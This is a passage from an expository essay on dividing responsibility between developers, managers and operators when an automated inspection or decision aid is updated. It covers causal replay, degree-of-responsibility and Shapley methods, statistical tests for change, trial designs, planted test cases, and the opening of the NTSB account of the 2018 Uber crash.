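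Under the experiment's scoring, accepting this item earns 0.84 points on average and rejecting it loses 0.89. Accepting it was therefore 100 percent reasonable, although it turned out badly, and rejecting it would have been 18 percent reasonable. Douer and Meyer chose this formula so that an action only slightly worse than the best one still gets a high rating. But the percentages depend on the point scale. If the factory multiplied all the experiment's scores by 10, rejecting the item would be practically 0 percent reasonable. An investigator can rely on how the actions rank, but not on the percentages unless there is a reason to use a particular point scale.

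The information share also describes an ideal operator. An inspector who accepted the item without looking at it would get the same 16 percent.

### Replaying the whole chain

To include the developer and the manager, we need a model of how their decisions led to the injury. A structural causal model has one equation for each event, which determines the event from earlier events and chance. Unrolling the model over time gives each variable a separate copy for each moment, such as the device's version in March and in April. An update is then another event in the chain, so the model doesn't require anything to be stationary.

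The equations for the cracked item start with the device's light. The old version of the device would have shown red, because it made all its errors on dark items, but the new version showed green. The inspector examines glossy items by eye if retrained to do so, and otherwise follows the light. The item leaves the factory if the inspector accepts it.

We can now change one decision at a time and work out what would have followed:

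- If the developer had not shipped the update, the light would have been red and the inspector would have rejected the item.
- If the manager had arranged retraining, the inspector would have examined the item and rejected it, provided the inspector could see this particular crack.
- If the inspector had rejected the item, it would not have reached the customer.

Whether the inspector would have seen this crack by eye is a matter of luck. The inspector judges nine items in ten correctly without the light, but the record does not show whether this item is one of them. The factory could find out by mixing the returned item in with others and asking the inspector to judge them all by eye. If the inspector misses the crack, retraining would probably not have prevented this injury. We will assume the inspector sees it.

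Chance events have to stay the same in each replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which analyses failures of AI agents, explains that rerunning a process from an early step also redraws every later chance event, so an irrelevant early step seems to matter. Suppose a retrained inspector had a one-in-ten chance of missing the crack, and missed it. If we replayed that morning with a different lunch menu and redrew the chance events, the inspector would catch the crack nine times in ten, and the menu would look like the main cause of the injury.

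### The degree of responsibility

All three decisions pass the test, but some harms have causes that fail it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), therefore ask how many other things would have to change before a given choice made a difference. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is

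1 / (N + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter for the winner has a degree of 1. A choice that would make no difference under any permitted change has a degree of 0.

In the factory, N is 0 for the developer, the manager and the inspector, so each has a degree of 1. Suppose a supervisor had also sped up the line, leaving no time to examine items. Neither retraining the inspector nor keeping the old speed would then have helped without the other.

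| Decision | Other changes needed (N) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developer ships the update | 0 | 1 |
| Manager skips retraining | 1 | 1/2 |
| Supervisor speeds up the line | 1 | 1/2 |
| Inspector accepts the item | 0 | 1 |

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that experiments have found that the rule qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. But the rule ignores the order of events, which matters to people. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes a scenario in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win $1,000 each if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. Either could have won the money for both by tossing the other face, so the rule gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet 92 percent of participants thought that Jones would blame Cooper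 more than Cooper would blame Jones.

The psychologist Spellman's 1997 model explains this by how much each event changed the probability of the outcome. Jones's toss left the chance of winning at 50 percent, and Cooper's reduced it to 0. The same method works for the cracked item. With the old version, the chance that the item would get through was 0. If everyone expected the manager to arrange retraining, shipping the update raised the chance to 10 percent. Skipping the retraining raised it to 50 percent, and the green light raised it to 100 percent. The inspector's acceptance added nothing, because the item was already certain to get through.

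This gives 10 points to the developer, 40 to the manager, 50 to chance and none to the inspector. If nobody had expected retraining, the developer would get 50 points and the manager none. Spellman's approach also doesn't match some of people's judgments. In one scenario, someone poisons a man and someone else then shoots him dead. Participants rated the shot as the more important cause, although the poison had already made his death almost certain.

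The 1/(N + 1) rule works poorly for operators because it gives whoever has the final say a degree of 1, no matter how good the device was or how little reason there was to doubt it.

Chockler and Halpern deal with this by also defining a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed before acting. Despite its name, it takes no account of intentions. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

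The inspector's degree of blame is 0 because the inspector believed that the device was never wrong about glossy items. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what someone should have known. If half of the glossy items are defective, then half of the glossy items that get a green light from the new version are defective too. An inspector who had read an accurate update notice would have a degree of blame of 1/2 for accepting such an item without looking at it.

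### Decisions that depend on other decisions

Changing one decision can also change later decisions. Suppose the developer ships the update in March but would have shipped it in April if March had been impossible, and the injury happens in May. To prevent the injury, we would have to change the March decision and stop the April release. Under the ordinary test, the March release and the absence of an April release are therefore a joint cause, which is odd because nothing happened in April. The 1/(N + 1) rule reduces the developer's degree of responsibility to 1/2, so a developer who is more determined to ship gets a smaller share.

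*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses this problem for several agents who act in sequence, each of whom sees only part of the situation. A decision can be part of the cause only if the agent's information state, meaning whatever the agent bases the decision on, would have been the same in the alternative history. In that history, the developer would have known in April that the update was not yet out, so the April decision becomes a background condition. The method does not reduce a person's share for background conditions that person created, so the developer gets a share of 1.

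In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. A widely used definition by Halpern and Pearl makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. The new definition therefore doesn't count the bodyguard's choice as a cause, since the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The same reasoning would apply to a bank clerk who chooses which payments to check when a fraudster can see that choice.

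Triantafyllou and colleagues then average over all the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome, instead of using only the one most unfavourable to the person. They tested this on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. In one five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 ways one team could have won by playing differently. One player had three ways to win by changing only the opening card, and the other had two. When the researchers counted only distinct causes, the player with two ways had the larger share. As they counted more of the 19 ways, most of the responsibility shifted to the other player.

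Another test measured how often older definitions included decisions that the players would have made with different information. In most games where a team made 12 decisions, the ordinary test wrongly included at least three of them, and the Halpern–Pearl definition at least two. Correcting errors in the older definitions changed the two players' shares by a combined maximum of 50 to 112 percentage points, depending on the method. These tests assumed that the analyst knew every player's strategy and every relevant chance event, which investigators rarely do.

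### Effects that pass through other people

We can know that a different decision would have prevented a harm without knowing how. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the part of a decision's effect that passes through later decisions from the part that passes through the environment. In the paper's main example, a simulated clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends each treatment, and the clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82 percent chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

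To divide this effect, the researchers construct a hybrid history. The clinician follows the AI at step 10, as actually happened, but afterwards both behave as they would have if the clinician had overridden it. The treatment succeeds in 37 percent of these histories, so 37 percentage points of the effect pass through the later decisions. The other 45 come from the patient's changed condition. If this second part were instead measured by changing step 10 and keeping all later decisions as they were, the two parts might not add up to the total, as the researchers confirmed in another test.

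The researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide the part of an action's effect that passes through later decisions. They add the participants' responses one at a time, measure how much each addition changes the result, and average those changes over all possible orders. In 600 failed treatments, they found 8,728 alternative actions that would very probably have led to success. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's parts separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95 percent, while the Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect. The clinician's share shrank as the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, and it reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

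This division matters after an AI update, when a clinician may be able to predict how a drug will affect the patient but not how the new version will respond later. The researchers suggest that the clinician in the example would then receive 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision at step 10, excluding the 26.5 percent that passes through the AI's later recommendations.

In the factory, not shipping the update would have changed the outcome only through the inspector, who would have rejected the item because of the red light. By the same logic, the developer's blame depends on whether the developer could have predicted that the inspector would follow the light. One weakness of the method is that it may give no share of the effect to a manager who influences outcomes only by instructing others. In a test with two simulated robots and an AI planner that could only give them instructions,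 the planner's share was zero, even though it changed its instructions in response to one robot's different choice.

### Causing a harm and being able to prevent it

The manager did nothing to the cracked item, so skipping the retraining could have helped cause the injury only if an omission can be a cause. The methods above treat an omission as a decision like any other, but some recent work in logic does not.

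Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), imagine two killers who each add half of a lethal dose to a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. The waiter helped to cause the attempted murder but could not have prevented it, because one of the killers would have served the drink instead. The guard could have prevented it but did not cause it, because in this account doing nothing is never a cause. Only the killers both caused it and could have prevented it. The example proves that neither kind of responsibility implies the other. On their view, the manager, like the guard, could have prevented the harm but did not cause it.

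Counting every missed opportunity to prevent a harm as a cause would include a great many people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a checker should not inherit responsibility for an error it could have caught if nobody assigned it to look for that error. This limit is sensible, but it depends on the checker's duties. By this standard, the manager's omission counts if retraining was part of the manager's job, while the same omission by a colleague without that duty does not.

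Who is responsible also depends on what we hold fixed about other people. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) defines an agent as passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome while the other agents' actions stayed fixed. If we hold the inspector's acceptance fixed, the old version of the device would not have prevented the harm, so only the inspector is responsible. If we instead hold fixed the inspector's habit of following the light, the developer is responsible too. Mu and Oren distinguish passive responsibility from active responsibility, where the others could not have prevented the outcome, and from contributive responsibility, where the agent was a necessary part of a group that produced it. They tried three numerical measures of each kind on a repeated game, and the measures gave different results over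 time.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) sets a higher standard, under which an agent is responsible only if, at some point before the harm, the agent could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did. The inspector could have guaranteed this, but the developer and the manager could not, because the inspector could have accepted the item even with a red light or after retraining.

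Sometimes nobody meets the standard for responsibility, which leaves a responsibility gap. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories on three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and the fish in a lake die if it receives waste from two factories. The first factory chooses lake A. The second chooses lake C, although lake B was available. The third can use only A or C, so fish will die whatever it does. The second factory could not have guaranteed a good outcome by choosing B, because the third could still have chosen A.

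Mohsen and Naumov suggest designing systems so that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that if any assignment of the decisions achieves this, k agents are enough, and they give an efficient procedure for finding such an assignment. For example, the factory could let a second inspector block any item. However, in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) treat shared responsibility as a problem because it obscures who is accountable. They prove that two decision-makers can avoid sharing responsibility only if one of them decides alone. A factory with two inspectors must therefore choose between a backup and one clearly accountable person.

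### How far can we trust the shares?

Every replay relies on a model of how people would have reacted, and records alone are often not enough to build one. Suppose that untrained inspectors catch 50 percent of a certain kind of defect and trained ones catch 60 percent. If an untrained inspector misses one, we cannot tell from these rates alone whether training would have prevented the miss.

If training never makes anyone miss a defect they would otherwise have caught, the probability that it would have prevented the miss is 20 percent, because training prevents 10 of every 50 misses. If luck affects trained and untrained inspectors independently, the probability is 60 percent. It could be 100 percent if trained inspectors catch everything that untrained ones miss but overlook other defects. All three models fit the records equally well. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues choose between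 such models by assuming a regular relationship between luck and outcomes, but they acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions. They suggest reporting a range instead of one number, which here would be 20 to 100 percent.

With software, an investigator can often replay the events instead of modelling them. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step in an AI agent's failed run, reruns all the later steps, and checks whether the agent now succeeds. *AUDITA* (2026) applies the 1/(k + 1) rule to incidents involving several AI agents, where k has the same role as N above. It first removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then checks the remaining causes by replay. It rules out false accusations only if the software versions are fixed, and otherwise limits how often they occur. A supplier that overwrites the old version with each update therefore destroys some of the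 evidence. An investigator can't replay the inspector's decision, because the inspector now knows about the injury, so the best substitute is to test similar inspectors on similar items.

The shares also depend on which variables the analyst includes. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model includes only the two throws, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because her throw decides the outcome only if Billy doesn't throw. If the model also includes whether each rock hits the bottle, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. The outcome then depends on Suzy's throw, so her degree rises to 1.

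The manager's degree of responsibility can also depend on which facts we allow to vary. Suppose the inspector could not have seen the crack even after retraining. If we treat this as luck and hold it fixed, the manager's degree is 0. If we instead treat the inspector's ability to see the crack as something that might have been different, changing that one fact makes retraining decisive, and the manager's degree is 1/2.

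One reply is to restrict which changes the analyst may consider. Chockler and Halpern would let us exclude the case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, who never misses, still fails to hit the bottle. This returns Suzy's degree of responsibility to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes into account how normal or typical the alternatives are. People can still disagree about what is normal, but the model makes the disagreement explicit, so a manager can point to the disputed variable and argue that it does not belong in the model.

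The degrees of responsibility for the cracked item add up to 3, both with and without the supervisor. The total can exceed 1 because each degree separately measures how close one decision came to making the difference, and several decisions can be decisive at once. This is a problem only if someone uses the degrees to divide a fixed sum, such as damages.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for a harm between decisions. If two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, they crash. Had both braked, the first would have had a 20 percent chance of failing to stop and the second a 60 percent chance, so the chance of both failing and crashing would have been 12 percent. Not braking therefore raised the chance of a crash by 88 percentage points. The first car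 gets 64 of those points and the second gets 24, because braking would have been more likely to stop the first car.

For the cracked item, this method gives the developer, the manager and the inspector a third each. Adding the supervisor changes the shares to 42 percent each for the developer and the inspector, and 8 percent each for the manager and the supervisor. But if one person had both skipped the retraining and sped up the line, that person would get 33 percent, twice the combined share of the manager and the supervisor. The shares now add up to 1, but they depend on how the factory divided its jobs.

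In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that using Shapley values can assign people more blame simply for contributing more to a shared task. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. After a failure, they ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If not, they hold the AI and the designers of its hand-over rule responsible. If so, they hold the person responsible for cases the AI passed on, but still hold the AI and the designers responsible for cases it kept. They do this even though passing those cases on would not have changed the outcome, because they think an AI should always consider asking for help. Their answer therefore depends on what the AI and its designers should have done.

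## How can a changing share be estimated from records and trials?

The colour of the light and the inspector's decision are enough to calculate the operator's share when nothing changes. To follow a changing share, the factory also has to record what might have changed. A useful log would include, for each item:

- the date and time, and the device's software version and threshold
- the device's output, even if the inspector did not see it
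- the inspector's judgement before seeing the light, where possible, and again afterwards
- the final action, which may differ from the inspector's judgement if a supervisor steps in
- the true condition of the item once someone finds out, and how they found out
- which inspector it was, their training, and how long they had worked with this version

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which examines college advisers who work with an algorithm, similarly recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs together with records of how people interpreted and acted on them.

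An item's true condition and the inspector's judgement before the light appears are both hard to record well. If the factory relies only on complaints, it learns about defects that got through but not about good items that the inspector scrapped. Examining a random sample of both accepted and rejected items avoids this. Asking for a judgement before the light appears can change how the inspector works, since people may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The factory could ask for this early judgement on a random tenth of the items and check whether the final decisions on them differ from those on the rest.

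### Choosing the period

The simplest method is to calculate a separate share for each month or other fixed period. The random error in each estimate shrinks as the number of decisions grows. For an inspector who agrees with the light nine times in ten when half of the lights are red, the true share is 0.47, and the standard error is about 0.13 with 50 decisions, 0.07 with 200 and 0.03 with 1,000. Douer and Meyer scored only 50 decisions per person with each device, but they averaged the results across 30 people.

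Small samples also cause a systematic error, because chance patterns make the light seem more informative than it is. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the size of this error. With two colours and two actions, the estimate of H(X|Y) is too low by about 1.44/n bits on average, which is 0.03 bits for 50 decisions. The error grows with the number of categories. Including the previous ten lights gives 2,048 possible sequences, so the estimate from 10,000 items would be roughly 0.15 bits too low. Bâ recommends a correction for samples of up to 200 and finds that it makes little difference from 500, but those limits come from tables with few categories.

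Longer periods reduce both errors but mix old behaviour with new. For the inspector whose share falls by about 0.02 a month in a log of 200 decisions a month, an average over the latest 12 months has a standard error below 0.02 but is about 0.12 above the current share. An average over three months has a standard error of 0.035 and is 0.03 too high, which is close to the best compromise for this rate of change. The analyst doesn't know the rate in advance, so trying several lengths makes sense.

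The analyst should split the log at the date of each known update so that no period spans one, and should report separately on the first days after the update, when the inspector is still adjusting.

A third option is a model in which the share varies smoothly. For example, logistic regression can predict the chance of a rejection from the colour, the date and the combination of the two, and the analyst can then calculate the share for any date from these predictions. For the slowly changing inspector, the model would use all 4,800 decisions from the two years. If the decline was steady, the estimate at the end would have a standard error of about 0.025 and no lag. If the inspector had changed abruptly, the model would wrongly spread the change over many months. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of statistical tests, warns that regression-based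 tests can be systematically wrong when the model has the wrong form. Allowing the share to jump at each known update removes one likely cause of this error.

Rare signals make every method much less precise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the inspector's rejection rate after a red light has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, an analyst needs about 62 red lights from before the fall and 62 from after it. Each period then needs 124 items if half of the lights are red, but 6,200 if one in a hundred is, and something else may well change while that many items are inspected. In the dairy control room, where a sensor fails about once a month, collecting 62 failures would take more than five years.

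### Testing for a change

Two shares estimated from different periods will almost always differ a little by chance. One test for a real change uses I(X;T|Y), the information that the period gives about the decision once we know the colour. If the inspector responds to each colour in the same way in both periods, the true value is 0. The estimate will still usually be above 0, so we need to know how large it could be by chance.

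The test statistic is

G² = 2N × I(X;T|Y),

where N is the number of decisions in both periods together and the information is in natural units (bits multiplied by 0.693). Marinescu (2026), in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, shows that 2N times the estimated mutual information between two variables is exactly the statistic of a classical test of independence, the likelihood-ratio test. The version here applies that test within each colour and adds the results.

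If nothing has changed and the log is large, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on its degrees of freedom. With two actions and two periods, each colour contributes one degree of freedom, for a total of two. G² then exceeds 5.99 only 5 percent of the time, so 5.99 serves as the cutoff. An estimate of 0.02 bits from 200 decisions gives a G² of about 5.5, just below the cutoff. The same estimate from 400 decisions gives about 11.1, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in only about one in 250 tests.

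With 200 decisions, chance alone produces an average estimate of 0.007 bits. An analyst can subtract this when reporting the size of a change, but should leave it in for the test, because the cutoff of 5.99 already allows for it.

A significant result means that the decisions after at least one colour have changed, but the share may not have. If the inspector switches from obeying the light to doing the opposite, the share is 0 in both months but G² is very large. Conversely, if red lights become rarer and the inspector responds to each colour as before, the share rises but the test should find nothing. Decisions can also change because the items have changed, for example when defects become rare. Analysts should therefore report the share, the test result and the rejection rate after each colour.

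The chi-squared cutoff can be misleading when some combinations of colour, action and period are rare. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023) recommend a permutation test instead in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*. The analyst shuffles the period labels among items of the same colour, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled logs give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the change is significant at the 5 percent level.

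Both versions assume that decisions are independent, which is doubtful when one person makes them all. Suppose an inspector handles 100 items a day and is equally likely each day to obey the light throughout or to decide every item by coin flip. The inspector's method differs in half of all pairs of days, and the test will almost certainly report a change for those pairs. Its false alarm rate is therefore about 50 percent instead of 5 percent, even though the inspector's habits are stable over the year.

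*Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) applies the same kind of statistic to successive values of one sequence. An analyst can use it to check whether overruling the light on one item helps to predict overruling it on the next. If so, the analyst should shuffle whole days instead of single items. The analyst then cannot compare one day with another, because two days provide only two independent observations of the operator's mood.

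### Trials with repeated exposure

Records alone cannot show how the inspector would have developed without the device. A randomised trial can, if it lasts long enough and assigns people to the right sequences of device use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published since 2023. Only 51 measured whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use. Of the trials that reported how many decisions each person made, half had 28 or fewer per person, too few to reveal a gradual change.

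Wang and Baiocchi define four effects at a given time by comparing people with different histories. Suppose a factory runs such a trial for six months, with these results in the last month:

| Light in months 1–5 | Light in month 6 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 84% |
| Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

- The global effect compares people who always had the light with people who never did: 88 − 70 = 18 points.
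- The immediate effect compares people who have just received it with people who never did: 84 − 70 = 14 points.
- The habituation effect compares people who always had it with people who have just received it: 88 − 84 = 4 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost it with people who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Estimating the two separately helps to distinguish a change in the operator from a change in the conditions. If defects become harder to see, the light may help even first-time users more than it would have in month one, so the immediate effect changes. The habituation effect is the part that comes from having used the light before.

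If the habituation effect is negative, inspectors may have begun to follow the light blindly or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. Calculating the operator's share for each group would also help, because following the light lowers the share and ignoring it usually raises it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to measure all four effects throughout a trial. Some people always receive the advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it at staggered times. A trial with five stages has ten groups: always, never, four starting times and four stopping times. People who haven't started yet also count as "never", and those who haven't stopped yet also count as "always", so the trial uses their data twice.

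Wang and Baiocchi compare the double wedge with two common designs. The first assigns each person to have the advice always or never. It estimates the global effect more efficiently than the double wedge, but can't estimate the other three effects. The second randomizes whether to show the advice for each decision. Wang and Baiocchi's abstract describes both designs as biased, but in their derivations only the second gives a biased estimate of the global effect.

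The bias arises because people who see the advice half the time adapt less than they would if they always saw it. The table below applies Wang and Baiocchi's formulas to a long trial in which the device is right 87.5 percent of the time and inspectors see its light for half the items.

| How behaviour changes | Assumed strength | Error in the estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: agreeing more, whether or not the light is right | With constant exposure, agreement rises by 20 points | 7.5 points too low |
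| Alert fatigue: agreeing less after wrong lights | Agreement would fall by 20 points if every light were wrong | 0.9 points too high |
| Calibrated reliance: learning when to agree | With constant exposure, agreement rises by 20 points for right lights and falls by 20 for wrong ones | 10 points too low |

In this model, automation bias makes the advice look less useful than it is. Agreeing with the device more often improves accuracy because the device is usually right, but the trial misses half of that improvement. The model leaves out the possibility that the errors the inspector stops catching are worse than the ones the device prevents.

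Raji and Liu (2025) showed in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that researchers can underestimate an effect because of how they assign cases to judges, even when the same cases receive advice.

The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many people, because each one adds only one independent history. In simulations where automation bias had the strength shown in the table, it needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than per-decision randomisation. With half that strength it needed about 833, and for alert fatigue about 5,827. The median trial in the review had 89 people. A factory with ten inspectors could put one in each of the ten groups but would learn almost nothing, whereas a supplier with hundreds of customers could run a useful trial.

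The design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that participants do not influence each other. If the algorithm were updated in month three, the results would mix habituation to the old version with first impressions of the new one. Inspectors who share a break room may need to be in the same group because they could influence each other.

### Influence or agreement?

A field experiment at a selective US university shows how much agreement and influence can differ. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 by their predicted chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applications. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

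Officers admitted more of the applicants with high displayed scores, so a log would show an association between score and decision. Under the ResQu formula, this would count as dependence and lower the officers' share. But where the models disagreed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The officers' decisions and the models' scores mostly reflected the same qualities in the applicants.

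The result does not rule out some influence, because the confidence interval extends to an increase of 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so that increase would mean about a quarter more admissions. Where the two scores disagreed, they differed by only about two points on average, and officers might respond more to a larger difference.

The factory can separate agreement from influence by hiding the light on randomly chosen items. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment when the device still records the advice it would have given. Two inspectors might each have a d′ of 2.3 and work with the stronger device. One ignores the light and agrees with it on 78 percent of items, whether or not it is visible. The other uses it ideally and agrees on 90 percent of items when it is visible and 78 percent when it is hidden, so seeing the light raises agreement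 by 12 points. The second inspector's share is 47 percent with the light and 77 percent without it, so the hidden items also provide the baseline that the formula lacks.

Hiding the light on 500 of 10,000 items would cause about 29 extra errors by the second inspector. The estimate may also be slightly inaccurate, because an inspector who notices that the light is missing may look more carefully.

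Courts have run trials of this kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) analyses one in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The same judge decided cases with and without recommendations, so seeing earlier ones could have affected later decisions. According to Wang and Baiocchi, another analysis of this trial found no sign of this effect but may have had too little data to detect it. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in Utah, in which arrested people did not know which group they were in.

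### Planted cases and the limits of experiments

Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, and much harder once a hospital has good evidence that an alarm saves lives. Deliberately showing false advice is worse. Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to show officers scores chosen to be unfavourable, so they randomised between two equally defensible models. A factory could do the same with two software versions of similar accuracy. The double wedge raises a related problem. A hospital that introduces a tool in stages naturally has groups that start late, but it would need a good reason to take a helpful tool away from anyone.

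Planted cases avoid much of this difficulty because a wrong decision about them harms nobody. The factory could put items with known defects on the line, choose at random whether the inspector sees a red light, a green light or no light for each one, and remove them before shipping. This would measure the light's influence directly. Planting also supplies more examples of rare failures. If the device makes a dangerous error on one item in a thousand, the factory would need 100,000 ordinary items to observe 100 such errors, but it can plant 100 in a few weeks. If the inspector catches 80 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

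Airports already do this on a large scale. Their X-ray systems project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of real bags, then tell security officers whether they found the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one European airport detected 88 percent of these threats. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

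But officers may recognise some of the images as fake. When 51 officers rated 600 of them, 34 percent appeared to have a visual flaw, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or to show an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8 percent for threats projected onto bags and 65 percent for those projected onto loose items in a tray. An officer who learns to spot the fakes could score well and still miss real weapons.

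Planted cases also change the behaviour they are used to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Airports plant threats partly to exploit this effect, which *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* also describes. The detection rate therefore applies to officers who work with planted threats, and it would probably fall if the airport stopped planting them. In the factory, inspectors would learn to distrust a good device if too many planted items had a wrong light, so the factory has to keep these items rare and use the same proportion before and after an update.

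Some settings allow neither method. A planted emergency in an intensive care unit could draw staff away from a real patient, and an air traffic controller cannot safely practise on live aircraft. Simulators and past cases are safer, although people may work differently when they know nothing is at stake.

### A worked report

Suppose the factory updates its device and compares four weeks on the old version with four weeks on the new one, leaving out the first two weeks after the update. In both periods it also hides the light for 200 randomly chosen items.

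| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a visible light | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights among them | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected after red / green | 75% / 20% | 88% / 10% |
| H(X\|Y), in bits | 0.758 | 0.493 |
| H(X), in bits | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Operator's share | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 0.71–0.84 | 0.42–0.59 |
| Agreement with a visible light | 78% | 89% |
| Agreement with a hidden light | 66% | 76% |

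The inspector's share fell by 0.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.37. Correcting for small-sample bias would change each share by less than 0.01. The light was red equally often in both periods, so a change in the alarm rate cannot explain the fall. I(X;T|Y) is 0.017 bits, which gives a G² of 23.4 for the 1,000 decisions, far above the cutoff of 5.99.

These figures treat all decisions as independent. To allow for good and bad days, the analyst recalculates the difference many times, each time drawing whole days at random from each period. If this increases the standard error by half, the interval widens to between 0.11 and 0.43, and the fall is still clear.

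Agreement rose by 10 points even when the inspector could not see the light, so the new version more often reaches the same verdict as the inspector independently. This may be why the share fell. Seeing the light added 12 points of agreement before the update and 13 after it. The confidence interval for this 1-point increase runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 11, even before allowing for differences between days. The factory therefore has good evidence that the share fell, but not that the inspector now relies more on the device. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many items.

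## How do investigators and the law treat a system that changed before the harm?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how Uber had changed both the car and the operator's job before the crash.

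### How the safeguards disappeared

The car, a Volvo XC90, came from the factory with functions that could warn the driver about a pedestrian ahead and brake automatically. Uber switched these functions off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Uber's system was slower to brake in emergencies. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for a second, without alerting the operator, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

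At first, each car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after fitting a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Uber said the change let it run more test vehicles. Vasquez had joined in June and begun her training as a note-taker, and she became a sole operator on 25 October. By the time of the crash, she had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

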